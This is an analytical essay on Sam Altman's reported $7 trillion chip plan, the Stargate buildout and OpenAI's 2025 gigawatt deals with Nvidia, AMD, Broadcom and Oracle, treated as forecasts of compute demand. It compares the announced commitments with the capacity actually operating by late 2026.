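# Sam Altman's reported $7 trillion chip plan and the Stargate buildout as forecasts of compute demand

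## The $7 trillion report and Altman's answers to it

Sam Altman is the chief executive of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. In February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that he was seeking trillions of dollars, perhaps as much as $7 trillion, to expand the world's supply of AI chips and the electricity to run them. Altman joked about the number and then disowned it. In 2025 he announced Stargate, a $500 billion data-centre project, and later that year he told reporters that OpenAI would spend trillions of dollars. Each figure implies a forecast of the world's demand for computing power, and by late 2026 enough had been built and spent to check some of these forecasts.

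AI companies call computing power *compute*. They need it to train a model, which means repeatedly adjusting the model's internal numbers using huge quantities of data, and to run the model whenever somebody uses it, which is called inference. Most of this work happens on graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many simple calculations at once. Nvidia designs the leading GPUs, and Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes them in factories called fabs. One state-of-the-art fab can cost tens of billions of dollars, according to *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman is fundraising for a network of AI chips* (Ludlow, Bass and colleagues, 2024). Amazon, Google and Microsoft avoid that expense by designing their own chips and paying other companies to manufacture them.

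Chips also need power, and the industry measures a data centre's size by the electricity it can draw. A gigawatt is a billion watts, roughly the output of one nuclear reactor. Fortune (2024) compared five gigawatts with the power needs of a city like Miami.

A statement counts as a forecast if it gives a quantity and a date and someone takes responsibility for it. "The world will need a lot of compute" gives no quantity, and "$7 trillion" without a year can't be proved wrong. A number that an unnamed person gives a newspaper may accurately reflect what somebody said in a meeting without being what the speaker expected to happen. The cost of a plan is also different from demand, which is what buyers want and can pay for at the going price, so a plan can cost trillions even if it has no buyers.

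### What the Journal reported

The plan predates the $7 trillion figure. In January 2024, Ludlow and colleagues reported in Bloomberg that Altman wanted to build a global network of fabs with the top chipmakers because he expected a chip shortage near the end of the decade unless the industry acted at once. The sums then were in the billions, and talks with G42, an AI firm in Abu Dhabi, had aimed at $8 billion to $10 billion.

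The day before the Journal's story, Altman wrote on X that the world needed more "fab capacity, energy, datacenters, etc" than people were planning to build, and that OpenAI would try to help. The Algorithmic Bridge's *5 Reasons For Altman's Bold $7 Trillion Bet* reproduces the post, which includes no dollar figure.

The Journal's report, as extracted in Slashdot's *Sam Altman Seeks Trillions of Dollars To Reshape Business of Chips*, cited people familiar with the matter who said Altman was talking with investors, including the government of the United Arab Emirates, about a project to raise the world's chip-building capacity at a cost of several trillion dollars. Only one of those people gave the range of "as much as $5 trillion to $7 trillion". For scale, the Journal compared the sum with worldwide chip sales of $527 billion in 2023 and chip-making equipment sales of about $100 billion.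 At those rates, $7 trillion equals about thirteen years of chip sales or seventy years of equipment sales.

Tom's Hardware's *Sam Altman seeks $5 to $7 trillion* describes a proposed partnership between OpenAI, investors, chipmakers and power companies. Existing manufacturers such as TSMC would run the fabs, and OpenAI would commit to being a major customer. There was no word on how many fabs Altman had in mind or over how many years. OpenAI did not deny the talks. In a statement to the Journal, quoted in FOX Business' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman seeking 'trillions' to boost chip manufacturing for AI*, its spokesperson described "productive discussions" about chips, energy and data centres but did not mention the sum.

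A week later, Stephanie Palazzolo reported in The Information's *No, Sam Altman Isn't Raising Trillions of Dollars For Chips* that Altman had privately told people $7 trillion was the total all the participants would need to invest "over some period of years", in everything from land and power for data centres to chip manufacturing. On this account, the figure was his estimate of spending by the whole industry, not an amount he was asking anyone for.

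How extravagant $7 trillion is depends almost entirely on how long the spending would take, and the figure came without a date. Over five years, it comes to $1.4 trillion a year, more than two and a half times what the world spent on chips in 2023. The Algorithmic Bridge, defending the figure at the time, guessed that the project would take ten or twenty years. Over twenty years, $7 trillion comes to $350 billion a year, less than the world was already spending on chips.

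### The joke and the denials

Altman's early replies on X neither confirmed nor denied the number. On the Sunday after the report, he told critics they could "grind to help secure our collective future" or write Substacks about failure (Daniel, 2024, *Sam Altman's $7 trillion AI chip dream has him rounding on critics*). That reply defended a project without mentioning its size. In another post he wrote "why not 8", apparently meaning $8 trillion.

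Altman first disputed the figure on 21 February 2024, on stage with Intel's chief executive, Pat Gelsinger. "You can always find some anonymous source to say something, I guess," he said, according to Fierce Electronics, adding that nobody knew the real number. But he maintained that the world was going to need a lot of compute, and he still had not denied the talks with the UAE.

In March the podcaster Lex Fridman asked Altman about the $7 trillion figure again. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman answered that he had never said "We're raising $7 trillion", and that he jokes only once misinformation is already circulating. If Palazzolo's account is right, Altman could have used the number freely in private as a combined total for everyone involved, and could still truthfully have denied that he was *raising* it.

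He then gave Fridman the most careful version of his case. Perhaps 6 billion people own a phone and replace it every two years, he said, so the world buys about 3 billion phone chips a year, and a manufacturer that made 30 billion would not sell ten times as many. He thinks compute is more like energy, in that the world will use far more of it at a lower price, so an estimate of demand is meaningless unless it specifies a price. If compute is expensive, he expects people to save it for problems like trying to cure cancer, but if it's cheap, he will also have it read his email all day.

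This is respectable economics, and it is also a reason not to give a forecast. A demand curve without numbers is compatible with $1 trillion of spending or $10 trillion. Altman gave no numbers for the curve and said only that the amount would be "hard to reason about right now".

The New York Times published the fullest account of the original pitch in September 2024, after speaking to nine people close to OpenAI's discussions. The Oman Observer also ran the story, as *Behind OpenAI's audacious plan to make AI flow like electricity* (2024). Under the plan, the UAE would pay for several fabs, which would lower TSMC's costs and let Nvidia make more chips. OpenAI and others would put the chips into new data centres. Altman had visited TSMC's headquarters shortly after he began fundraising in late 2023. Two people briefed on the conversation said he told executives there that his vision would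 cost $7 trillion, take many years and involve 36 new fabs plus additional data centres.

The Times put the cost of a fab at up to $43 billion, so the 36 fabs would cost at most about $1.5 trillion. That is less than a quarter of the $7 trillion, so most of the money must have been for something other than chip factories. This fits Palazzolo's account of land, power and data centres much better than it fits the phrase "chip plan", which has been used for the figure ever since.

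OpenAI gave the Times its flattest denial: "We are not, nor have we ever been considering multitrillion-dollar projects." The spokesperson, Liz Bourgeois, added that global AI infrastructure, with everyone building, could cost trillions over several decades, while OpenAI itself was looking at hundreds of billions. The nine sources agreed about the hundreds of billions but said Altman had started in the trillions and scaled down.

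Both versions can be true only if the 36 fabs described what the world ought to build, not an OpenAI "project". That reading is generous but not absurd, since other companies were to own and run nearly all of the fabs. Most likely, Altman did use the $7 trillion figure in private, as the total cost to many parties over many years, and it reached the public as a sum he wanted to raise. Reporting by three news organisations supports this, but all of it relies on unnamed sources, some of whom may have spoken to more than one of the organisations.

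### The objections

TSMC would have had to run many of the plants, and one of the Times' sources said its executives found the idea so absurd that they began calling Altman a "podcasting bro". They had a serious reason to object, since a half-empty fab loses money fast and adding even a few on one customer's word was a large gamble. To reduce that risk, OpenAI would promise to buy the chips. But in 2024 OpenAI was taking in a little over $3 billion a year and spending about $7 billion, so its promise was not much security for even one $43 billion factory.

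Jim Keller, a chip designer at the AI-chip company Tenstorrent, answered the "why not 8" post with "I can do it for less than $1 trillion". Tom's Hardware's *Legendary chip architect Jim Keller responds to Sam Altman's plan* describes two ways he would save money. He would remove two or three of the layers of profit that companies add along the supply chain. He would also make chips much faster by matching the hardware to the software, which he conceded was harder.

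The first saving, cutting out three layers of profit, is not enough by itself to bring $7 trillion down to $1 trillion. Each layer would have to nearly double the price (1.9 × 1.9 × 1.9 is about 7), for land and power stations as well as for chips. Keller was probably responding to the headline, which described a plan to make chips, and his figure is less outlandish for that. His estimate then depends on making the chips faster.

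Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, based his whole argument on computers getting faster. Speaking in Dubai days after the report, he said that one must assume they will, and therefore "the total amount that you need is not as much", as DatacenterDynamics quoted him. Altman's price argument is the best reply. Faster chips make each calculation cheaper, and whether total spending falls depends on how buyers respond. If the price drops to a tenth, spending halves if use grows fivefold but doubles if use grows twentyfold. Altman has continued to expect the second outcome. At BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit, he still argued that the best course is to "flood the market" with compute, according to a transcript published by Rev. The blog Astral Codex Ten gave another reason to doubt that efficiency would be enough. It extrapolated that GPT-6, two generations after the then-current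 GPT-4, would need 10 gigawatts for a six-month training run. That calculation assumes that companies keep scaling up as before, which was the point in dispute.

Huang, who was sceptical of the plan, also said that the world had about $1 trillion worth of data centres and would have $2 trillion worth within four or five years. This is the only figure in the February 2024 argument that qualifies as a forecast, because it gives an amount and a deadline of 2028 or 2029 and comes from a named speaker.

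Others doubted that the $7 trillion was meant as a plan. The investor Sam Lessin called it showmanship, a matter of finding "the biggest number we can think of" (quoted in Mollman (2024), *Sam Altman and Elon Musk are 'playing a game of one-upmanship'*). The Times' later reporting counts somewhat against this. If Altman gave the figure to TSMC's executives privately, months before it leaked, he wasn't using it to impress the public, though he may have been trying to impress TSMC.

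### Trillions again, on the record

Within a year, Altman was again talking about trillions. On a London *Times* podcast in about February 2025, soon after the Stargate announcement, he said that $500 billion would not sound so big in a few years and that repeating the exercise would mean "raising $5 trillion for a cluster", according to the newsletter The AI Corner. In the same interview he said that the price of a given level of AI ability falls about tenfold a year. He evidently saw no conflict between the two claims, which is, in brief, his answer to Huang.

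In August 2025, Altman stopped speaking conditionally. At a dinner with reporters, he said that OpenAI's spending on building data centres would run into the trillions, and that this would happen in the "not very distant future", according to Axios' *Sam Altman*. Eleven months earlier, his spokesperson had said that the company had never considered such a thing. This time the claim came from Altman himself rather than an anonymous source, and OpenAI would be doing the spending. The money was now for data centres, mostly for inference, rather than fabs. Altman said OpenAI had better models that it couldn't offer because it lacked capacity, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Sam Altman admits OpenAI 'totally screwed up' its GPT-5 launch*. He also said that investors as a whole were overexcited about AI, and that OpenAI might need to invent a new kind of financial instrument to pay for the buildout.

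The August remark is a much better forecast than the $7 trillion figure, but it is still imprecise. "Trillions" means at least $2 trillion, and "not very distant" could mean 2028 or 2035.

Chip factories came up again in November 2025, in a dispute over government support for OpenAI. The company's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told a conference that it hoped the federal government would help guarantee the financing of its chips. With a loan guarantee, the government promises to repay lenders if the borrower can't, so the borrower pays less interest and can borrow more. After a day of criticism, Altman wrote that OpenAI neither had nor wanted guarantees for its data centres. It had discussed them only for chip factories in the United States, as part of a wider government effort, and had not formally applied, according to Reuters' *OpenAI discussed government loan guarantees for chip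 plants, not data centers*. David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, ruled out any federal bailout for AI.

Altman's distinction is real but narrower than it sounds. As Tom's Hardware pointed out, OpenAI had already sent the government a policy document that proposed manufacturing incentives for AI data centres too, and Senator Elizabeth Warren pressed both the administration and Altman about it over the following months. OpenAI was also still pursuing the oldest element of the $7 trillion idea, which was to have others carry the risk of building fabs ahead of demand. TSMC had balked at that risk, the UAE's money had run into national-security objections in Washington, and OpenAI was now discussing whether American taxpayers might carry some of it. No one specified how many fabs or how much money these talks involved. Altman did say in the statement that OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4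 trillion on compute over eight years.

### Scoring the $7 trillion

The $7 trillion figure can't be scored as Altman's forecast. He never stated it publicly as his own, and no version of it has a date firmer than "many years". Even the strongest version, from the TSMC meeting, is only an estimate of what 36 fabs and the accompanying data centres would cost, so it wouldn't be refuted if the fabs were never built.

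The $7 trillion figure makes more sense as a reported request for money than as a forecast of compute demand, provided the money was to come from a coalition rather than a single backer. The talks happened, and OpenAI's first statement all but confirmed them. The request failed quickly, since by September 2024 Altman had lowered the figure to hundreds of billions and no one had announced a fab.

The testable part of Altman's forecast is its direction. From January 2024 onwards he said consistently that the world would want far more compute than anyone was planning to build. But he would deserve little credit for being right about this, because Huang, who thought $7 trillion far too much, also expected the world's stock of data centres to double. Goldman Sachs notes that estimates of $4 trillion to $8 trillion of AI investment over five years are now common in market commentary. Their resemblance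 to the $7 trillion figure is partly luck, because a figure with no date and no agreed contents will eventually match some estimate. The totals also cover different things, since the analysts are not counting 36 new fabs paid for by the UAE.

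## The 2025 commitments: Stargate and the gigawatt deals

In November 2025, Altman said OpenAI had committed to spend $1.4 trillion on compute. That total covered ten months of deals, some of which were contracts and others outlines of contracts that the parties still had to negotiate. OpenAI announced each of its three big chip deals with a size in gigawatts and a start date, so the differences between them are easy to miss.

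### Stargate, from intention to commitment

On 21 January 2025, OpenAI and the Japanese investment group SoftBank announced a new company that "intends to invest $500 billion over the next four years" in American AI infrastructure for OpenAI. It would deploy the first $100 billion "immediately", according to OpenAI's *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025). The first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, the cloud and software company Oracle, and the Abu Dhabi investment fund MGX. SoftBank took responsibility for the finances and OpenAI for operations. The partners did not say how much each would invest, and they were still finalising the binding contracts. Stargate nevertheless had named backers and a deadline of January 2029, which the $7 trillion figure never had.

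The January announcement gave no size in gigawatts. Six months later, OpenAI's *Stargate advances with 4.5 GW partnership with Oracle* (2025) described it as a "commitment" to invest $500 billion in 10 GW. In July OpenAI also redefined Stargate as its "overarching AI infrastructure platform", which included its work with Oracle, SoftBank and CoreWeave (a company that rents out GPUs) as well as foreign investment in American sites. After that, nearly any American data centre built for OpenAI could count towards the $500 billion, whoever paid for it.

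On 23 September, OpenAI (2025) named five more sites, which brought Stargate to "nearly 7 gigawatts of planned capacity" and over $400 billion of investment over three years. OpenAI expected to secure the full $500 billion and 10 GW by the end of 2025, "ahead of schedule". Signing for capacity early doesn't put construction ahead of schedule, though, because the January schedule was for investing the money.

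The site figures are also maximums. OpenAI said that the Oracle sites "can deliver" over 5.5 GW and that two SoftBank sites "can scale to" 1.5 GW within 18 months. Those sites total 7 GW, not counting CoreWeave's projects or the original site in Abilene, Texas, which was to draw 1.2 GW when finished. At the time, OpenAI was running early work at part of the Abilene site, where Oracle had delivered the first racks of Nvidia chips in June.

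### Four deals and their terms

**Oracle** supplies sites and builds and equips the data centres, and OpenAI pays to use them. In July 2025 Oracle agreed to develop 4.5 GW of data centres for OpenAI beyond Abilene, though by September OpenAI was describing the capacity as "up to" 4.5 GW. OpenAI valued the partnership at more than $300 billion over five years, an average of $60 billion a year. That is twice the $30 billion a year that the Wall Street Journal had reported, according to *OpenAI Turns to Oracle for Compute*. OpenAI published no payment schedule to reconcile the two figures, and neither of its statements said when the first new capacity would be available. OpenAI called the deal an agreement but did not explain what would happen if it wanted less capacity.

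On 22 September 2025, OpenAI and Nvidia announced a letter of intent for OpenAI to buy at least 10 GW of Nvidia systems, with the first gigawatt due in the second half of 2026 (OpenAI, 2025). Nvidia intended to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI "progressively as each gigawatt is deployed", or about $10 billion per gigawatt. Huang told CNBC that this was "the first 10 gigawatts, I assure you of that", according to Salian's post on Nvidia's own blog, *NVIDIA, OpenAI Announce 'the Biggest AI Infrastructure Deployment in History'*.

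Nvidia was more careful with its shareholders, warning them in November that there was "no assurance" of a definitive agreement on "the OpenAI opportunity", according to a CNBC report reposted by Newsio (2025). Its chief financial officer, Colette Kress, confirmed in December that there was still no such agreement, according to Roytburg (2025), in *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed*. Two months later Huang said of the $100 billion, "It was never a commitment", according to Fortune (2026). He said OpenAI had invited Nvidia to invest up to that amount and Nvidia would decide one step at a time. He was right legally, since a letter of intent for "up to" $100 billion allowed Nvidia to invest nothing.

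**AMD**, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs, signed a definitive agreement with OpenAI for 6 GW of chips, with the first gigawatt to start in the second half of 2026. The companies announced the deal on 6 October (OpenAI, 2025). But OpenAI's binding commitment covered only the first gigawatt, according to AMD's *Form 8-K* (2025), a filing to the American securities regulator.

To encourage OpenAI to buy the other five gigawatts, AMD issued it a warrant, a right to buy shares at a fixed price, for up to 160 million AMD shares at one cent each. OpenAI earns the first batch once AMD has delivered the first gigawatt, and the full amount only if purchases reach 6 GW. AMD's share price must also pass a series of targets, the last being $600, about three times its level at the time. At $600, the shares would be worth $96 billion, and OpenAI would pay $1.6 million for them. The warrant expires on 5 October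 2030, the closest thing the AMD deal has to a deadline.

**Broadcom** helps other companies develop their own chips. On 13 October, OpenAI (2025) announced that the two companies would deploy 10 GW of accelerators (chips specialised for AI) that OpenAI was designing. They already had agreements to develop and supply the chips, and had signed a term sheet (an outline that usually precedes a binding contract) for the racks that would hold them. Deployment was to start in the second half of 2026 and finish by the end of 2029. The companies gave no price. Fortune (2025) noted that the deal had no investment or stock component, so money would flow only from OpenAI to Broadcom.

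All three chip deals were therefore due to begin in the same half-year. Nvidia and AMD each planned to start with a gigawatt. The Information reported that OpenAI expected to end 2025 with about 2.4 GW of computing capacity on Nvidia chips, so those two gigawatts alone would nearly double that capacity.

### Were the suppliers paying their own customer?

Critics called these deals circular. Nvidia would invest in OpenAI in exchange for stock, OpenAI would spend the money on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia would book the sale as revenue. This matters for forecasting because an order is weaker evidence of demand when the seller has supplied the buyer's money. In January 2026, Senator Warren wrote to Altman that Nvidia's investment would fund OpenAI's purchase "in large part" (Warren, 2026).

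The figures don't support "in large part". If a gigawatt costs $50 billion to build, Nvidia's $10 billion covers a fifth of it. Nvidia also planned to invest as each gigawatt was deployed, so others had to provide most of the money first. The AMD deal could provide more. OpenAI may sell the shares it earns, and $96 billion over 6 GW is $16 billion per gigawatt, or almost a third of the cost. That is the maximum, and it depends on AMD's share price roughly tripling. If it does, AMD's other shareholders bear the cost, because they own a smaller part of the company.

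Broadcom gave OpenAI neither cash nor shares, so the charge of circularity doesn't apply to 10 of the 26 GW of chips. It doesn't really fit Oracle either, where the concern is debt. Oracle and CoreWeave have to build before OpenAI pays them, and Warren cited a Financial Times estimate that OpenAI's partners had borrowed almost $100 billion to build its data centres. If OpenAI doesn't get the customers it expects, those partners still owe the money. This seems to me the more serious version of the complaint, though it concerns who bears the risk rather than whether the orders are genuine.

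When Stratechery's interviewer asked Altman in October 2025 who would pay for roughly a trillion dollars of deals, he replied, "I expect OpenAI revenue to pay for it" (Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI CEO Sam Altman About DevDay*). He agreed that suppliers would have to borrow in the meantime and said that OpenAI was working on ways to help them. The following month he predicted that OpenAI's annualised revenue, its current sales rate projected over a full year, would pass $20 billion by the end of 2025 and reach hundreds of billions by 2030 (techpartner.news' *OpenAI does not 'want government guarantees' for massive AI data center buildout*, 2025).

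In a narrower reply, Kress said that the roughly $500 billion of chip sales Nvidia expected for 2025 and 2026 included nothing from the new agreement with OpenAI, Roytburg reported. That is good evidence that Nvidia's near-term sales did not depend on its own $100 billion, but it doesn't show that OpenAI could pay for 10 GW.

Altman's reply rests on a forecast. The $1.4 trillion over eight years averages $175 billion a year, nearly nine times OpenAI's annualised revenue at the end of 2025. Warren took OpenAI's own projections of $100 billion in sales in 2028 and $200 billion in 2030, held sales at $200 billion from 2029 to 2033, and found a gap of up to $300 billion. She left out the $90 billion OpenAI projected for 2026 and 2027, and including it brings the gap closer to $210 billion. Her method also makes the pessimistic assumption that sales stop growing and the very optimistic one that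 OpenAI spends all its revenue on compute.

### What a gigawatt costs

Stargate's $500 billion for 10 GW works out to $50 billion per gigawatt. On 29 October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had committed to about 30 GW with a "total cost of ownership" of about $1.4 trillion, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Aims to Add 1 Gigawatt of Compute Per Week*. That is about $47 billion per gigawatt. Citi analysts independently estimated $50 billion per gigawatt for hardware, energy supply and construction, as quoted by Nenni in *OpenAI would have to spend over $1 trillion*.

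The two figures are closer than they should be, because they measure different things. Citi's covers only the cost of building. Altman's is total cost of ownership, which normally includes running the equipment as well, so it should be higher, but it is slightly lower. He may have expected costs to fall, or may have been rounding.

Renting capacity costs even more. Oracle's $300 billion deal for 4.5 GW works out to about $67 billion per gigawatt over five years, which has to cover Oracle's interest and profit. Telecomlive's *OpenAI’s compute rental outgo could see $207 billion shortfall, HSBC estimates* reports that the bank HSBC counts about 4 GW from OpenAI's cloud deals with Microsoft ($250 billion) and Amazon ($38 billion), or $72 billion per gigawatt. Dividing the dollar value of one of these rental deals by $50 billion therefore overestimates its capacity by a third or more.

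### Why the deals don't add up to their sum

A gigawatt in a chip deal and a gigawatt in a data centre deal usually refer to the same capacity. Oracle supplies the building and the power, but the site still needs chips from Nvidia, AMD or Broadcom. OpenAI expected just over 5 GW of Stargate sites to run more than 2 million chips, so a one-gigawatt site holds roughly 400,000.

The three chip deals can reasonably be added together, and TrendForce's *OpenAI Ramps Up Global Compute Power with NVIDIA, AMD, and Broadcom* (2025) put their total at 26 GW. Adding Stargate's sites to that total counts some capacity twice, because the sites will house some of the same chips. A CNBC report from Abilene, reposted by Newsio, described "a 17-gigawatt buildout", apparently adding Nvidia's 10 GW of chips to Stargate's nearly 7 GW of sites. But Kress said OpenAI was getting its Nvidia chips through cloud partners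 such as Microsoft and Oracle. AMD's contract lets third parties buy on OpenAI's behalf, and Broadcom's racks were to go into partners' data centres as well as OpenAI's own.

The overlap is only partial. Abilene opened with an older generation of Nvidia chips than the September deal was to start with, so that capacity probably falls outside the 26 GW. Together, the two sets of deals would come to 26 GW if the chip deals filled all 10 GW of Stargate sites, and 36 GW if they filled none. Altman's "about 30" is between those totals.

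By the same arithmetic, even if every Stargate site took chips from these three deals, 16 GW of chips would still need other sites. Capacity from the Microsoft and Amazon deals could house perhaps 4 GW of that. HSBC counted 36 GW of contracted capacity in all and expected only a third of it to be online by the end of the decade.

Altman's $1.4 trillion total included the announced deals with AMD, Broadcom, Nvidia, Oracle and other partners, according to an Axios report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Wants To Get To $1 Trillion a Year in Infrastructure Spend* (2025). The Standard's *OpenAI boss calls on governments to build AI infrastructure* listed the $300 billion Oracle partnership and the $500 billion Stargate project as parts of the total, although OpenAI counts Oracle's sites as part of Stargate. Neither account breaks the total down by deal.

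The word "committed" therefore overstated how firm the 30 GW was. The total included 10 GW from Nvidia under a letter of intent, 5 GW from AMD that OpenAI had no obligation to buy, and 10 GW from Broadcom with only a term sheet for the racks. AMD's first gigawatt was the only chip purchase of a stated size that the companies had disclosed as binding.

### A gigawatt a week

Altman distinguished these deals from a much larger aim. In *Abundant Intelligence* (September 2025), he wrote that OpenAI wanted "a factory that can produce a gigawatt of new AI infrastructure every week" and that reaching this rate would take years. On a livestream in October, he said "we're not committed to this yet" and that he hoped to bring the cost down to about $20 billion per gigawatt over the equipment's five-year life (quoted in Briefly's *5 interesting quotes from Sam Altman's livestream*).

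At that rate, OpenAI would add 52 GW a year and could build everything in its 2025 deals in about seven months. Building that much would cost about $1 trillion a year at $20 billion per gigawatt, or $2.4 trillion at the $47 billion implied by Altman's total. The aim depends on cutting the cost per gigawatt by more than half, and Altman did not explain how he would do this, according to Storyboard18's *Sam Altman unveils $1.4 trillion AI expansion plan*.

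The Information reported that Altman had gone further inside OpenAI, with a target of 250 GW within about eight years, and put the cost at $12.5 trillion at current prices. That is more than the $7 trillion Altman had disowned, and it would be for one company instead of a whole industry. Starting from 2.4 GW, OpenAI would need almost five years of building a gigawatt every week to reach the target, so it would have to be building at that pace by about 2029.

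### Plans to buy and forecasts of demand

A plan to buy is strong evidence of the buyer's expected needs only if backing out would be expensive. The first gigawatt of the AMD deal is therefore strong evidence of what OpenAI expected, and the Oracle contract probably is too, but the Nvidia letter is weak evidence. The rest of the AMD deal is more like an option, because OpenAI gains a great deal if it buys and loses only the unearned shares if it doesn't. HSBC's analysts listed OpenAI's freedom to adjust its commitments to match demand as an "unknown parameter", according to PYMNTS's *HSBC Says OpenAI Could Need $207 Billion of New Financing*.

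OpenAI later described its plans in much the same way. Its finance chief, Friar, wrote in *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that technical and commercial milestones help determine when projects advance, and that the company aims to add capacity "against credible demand". By that description, the gigawatt figures are the capacity OpenAI would like to be able to buy if there is enough demand.

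Stargate's target of $500 billion by January 2029 and Broadcom's target of 10 GW by the end of 2029 can still be tested as forecasts of what the companies would build. The goal of a gigawatt a week can't be tested because it has no date. Altman's prediction that sales will reach hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030 is the closest to a forecast of demand, because it is about what customers will pay. But it covers only OpenAI's customers, and OpenAI could miss it even if there were demand for all 30 GW, because customers could buy their AI from other companies.

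## What had been contracted and built by late 2026

On 29 April 2026, OpenAI announced that it had passed 10 GW of American AI infrastructure, Stargate's goal for 2029, and had added over 3 GW of that in the previous 90 days (*Building the compute infrastructure for the Intelligence Age*, 2026). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Meets Key AI Computing Capacity Goal Ahead of Schedule* (2026) reported that OpenAI was counting signed contracts. Its total was therefore much larger than the capacity in operation. A week earlier, Oracle had said that 200 MW were operating at Abilene, the only American Stargate site then running.

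### What counted towards the 10 GW

The January 2025 promise was to invest $500 billion, but OpenAI said in its April statement that it had "committed to securing 10GW" that month. OpenAI can "secure" a gigawatt by signing a contract for a building before construction starts. By April 2026 Stargate was also what Bloomberg called a "catchall brand", so a contract with any developer could count towards the target.

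OpenAI beat the 2029 date for signing contracts but missed a target it set later. In September 2025 it expected to have the full 10 GW committed by the end of that year, according to Constellation Research's *Stargate ramps as OpenAI, Oracle, Softbank outline 5 new data centers* (2025). If the April total was only just above 10 GW, OpenAI had about 7 GW in late January, roughly the amount it had described as planned four months before. The April statement gave no figure for money invested, so whether OpenAI has met its original investment promise can't be determined from it.

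OpenAI also offered a stricter test in its statement, arguing that financing and partnerships may change but what matters is "capacity coming online at scale, on time".

### What Epoch AI found at the sites

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI trends, has tracked that capacity site by site. Its researchers buy satellite images and compare them with building permits, company statements and sometimes drone footage. The chillers outside a building are especially useful because they indicate how much heat the chips inside will produce and therefore how much power the chips will draw. When Epoch knows the type and number of chips, it instead multiplies the number by the server power needed per chip, which is more reliable.

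This gives an estimate of *IT power*, the electricity available to the computing equipment alone. *Facility power* also includes cooling and lighting. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* converts IT power to facility power by multiplying it by about 1.2 for companies such as Google and Amazon and by 1.4 for most others. Companies often don't specify which they mean. Converge Digest's *OpenAI Infrastructure Tracker* lists Abilene at about 1.2 GW and the site in Shackelford County, Texas, at 1.4 GW, but the first figure is facility power and the second is IT power. Epoch puts Shackelford's facility power at about 2 GW.

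Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) found seven American sites with over 9 GW of planned facility power, nearly as much as New York City uses at its peak. Epoch has since updated its online directory entries for several of them. *OpenAI Stargate Abilene*, revised on 1 November, estimates that all eight buildings there are running. The pages for *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*, *OpenAI Stargate Milam* and *OpenAI Stargate Michigan*, last revised between May and July, show nothing running.

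| Site | Planned facility power (GW) | Planned IT power (GW) | Operating facility power (GW) | Epoch's completion estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abilene, Texas | 1.2 | 0.82 | about 1.2 | late 2026 |
| Shackelford County, Texas | 2.0 | 1.40 | 0 | late 2028 |
| Doña Ana County, New Mexico | 2.2 | 1.75 | 0 | end of 2028 |
| Milam County, Texas | 1.2 | 0.86 | 0 | end of 2028 |
| Port Washington, Wisconsin | 1.3 | no estimate | 0 | late 2028 |
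| Saline Township, Michigan | 1.4 | 0.99 | 0 | end of 2028 |
| Lordstown, Ohio | under 0.3 | no estimate | 0 | unknown |

Operating capacity at these sites therefore totals about 1.2 GW of facility power, or 0.8 GW of IT power, all at Abilene. That is about an eighth of the 10 GW, and it includes two buildings whose completion date is an estimate. Oracle said on 10 September that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW of IT power, but gave no date for the other two. Epoch estimated 1 November for those by assuming they would take seven months from the stage they had reached in March, as an earlier building had. By Epoch's own timeline, that earlier building took about eight months, which would move the date to late November. If the last two buildings are late, the total falls to about 0.9 GW of facility power.

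Epoch reports that its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true figure about 80% of the time. Its error at Abilene in April was larger. Four buildings looked finished in a March image, so Epoch put the site at 0.6 GW. After Oracle said that only 0.2 GW was operating, Epoch cut its estimate to 0.3 GW. It is hard to determine from satellite images of roofs and chillers whether the chips inside are running. Estimates for unfinished sites are even less certain. For those in New Mexico, Michigan and Milam County, Epoch took the date implied by a permit, a power contract or the usual pace of construction and added a year to be safe.

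The Stargate sites at Abilene and Lordstown were very different. Workers began clearing land at Abilene in May 2024, and about two and a half years later it had computing power equivalent to a million Nvidia H100 chips. By Epoch AI's count, only one data centre in the world had more. Lordstown is mainly a factory where SoftBank and the manufacturer Foxconn make servers and data-centre equipment. In April 2026, Epoch saw some cleared land there but no large data centre under construction, and the town had banned future ones. OpenAI had said in September 2025 that Lordstown and Milam County together could reach 1.5 GW within 18 months, or by about March 2027. Epoch doesn't expect Milam County to be finished until the end of 2028, although its first building was due by October 2026 and may be running before the whole site is finished.

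OpenAI also rents computers from Microsoft and CoreWeave, so these sites are only part of its supply. If OpenAI ended 2025 with the 2.4 GW of Nvidia capacity it expected, and has kept all of it, Abilene's growth since then brings the total to a little over 3 GW.

Epoch concluded in April that Stargate was "more than pure ambition" and still had time to finish by 2029. The schedule leaves very little slack, however. Epoch expects Shackelford's first building to open in August 2027 and its tenth in November 2028, two months before Stargate's four years end. Most of the 9 GW has to come online during 2028, so delays of even a few months would push several gigawatts past the deadline.

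### The $100 billion and Musk's objection

In January 2025, Stargate's partners promised to deploy $100 billion "immediately". Within a day, Elon Musk, whose company xAI competes with OpenAI, wrote on X that "they don't actually have the money" and that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited Musk to visit the first site, where work was already under way. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told CNBC that he could pay the $80 billion Microsoft had budgeted for its own data centres, which didn't address whether SoftBank had the money.

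Altman was right about the Abilene site, where land clearing began almost eight months before Stargate existed, but the first $100 billion can't have been spent on the sites "immediately". By Epoch's dates, Abilene was the only one of the seven sites under construction for the first six months, until Shackelford broke ground in August 2025. Epoch puts Abilene's total cost, including chips, at $31.2 billion. Only $7.8 billion worth of it was operating at the end of 2025, though actual spending was ahead of these figures because Epoch adds a building's cost when the building starts running.

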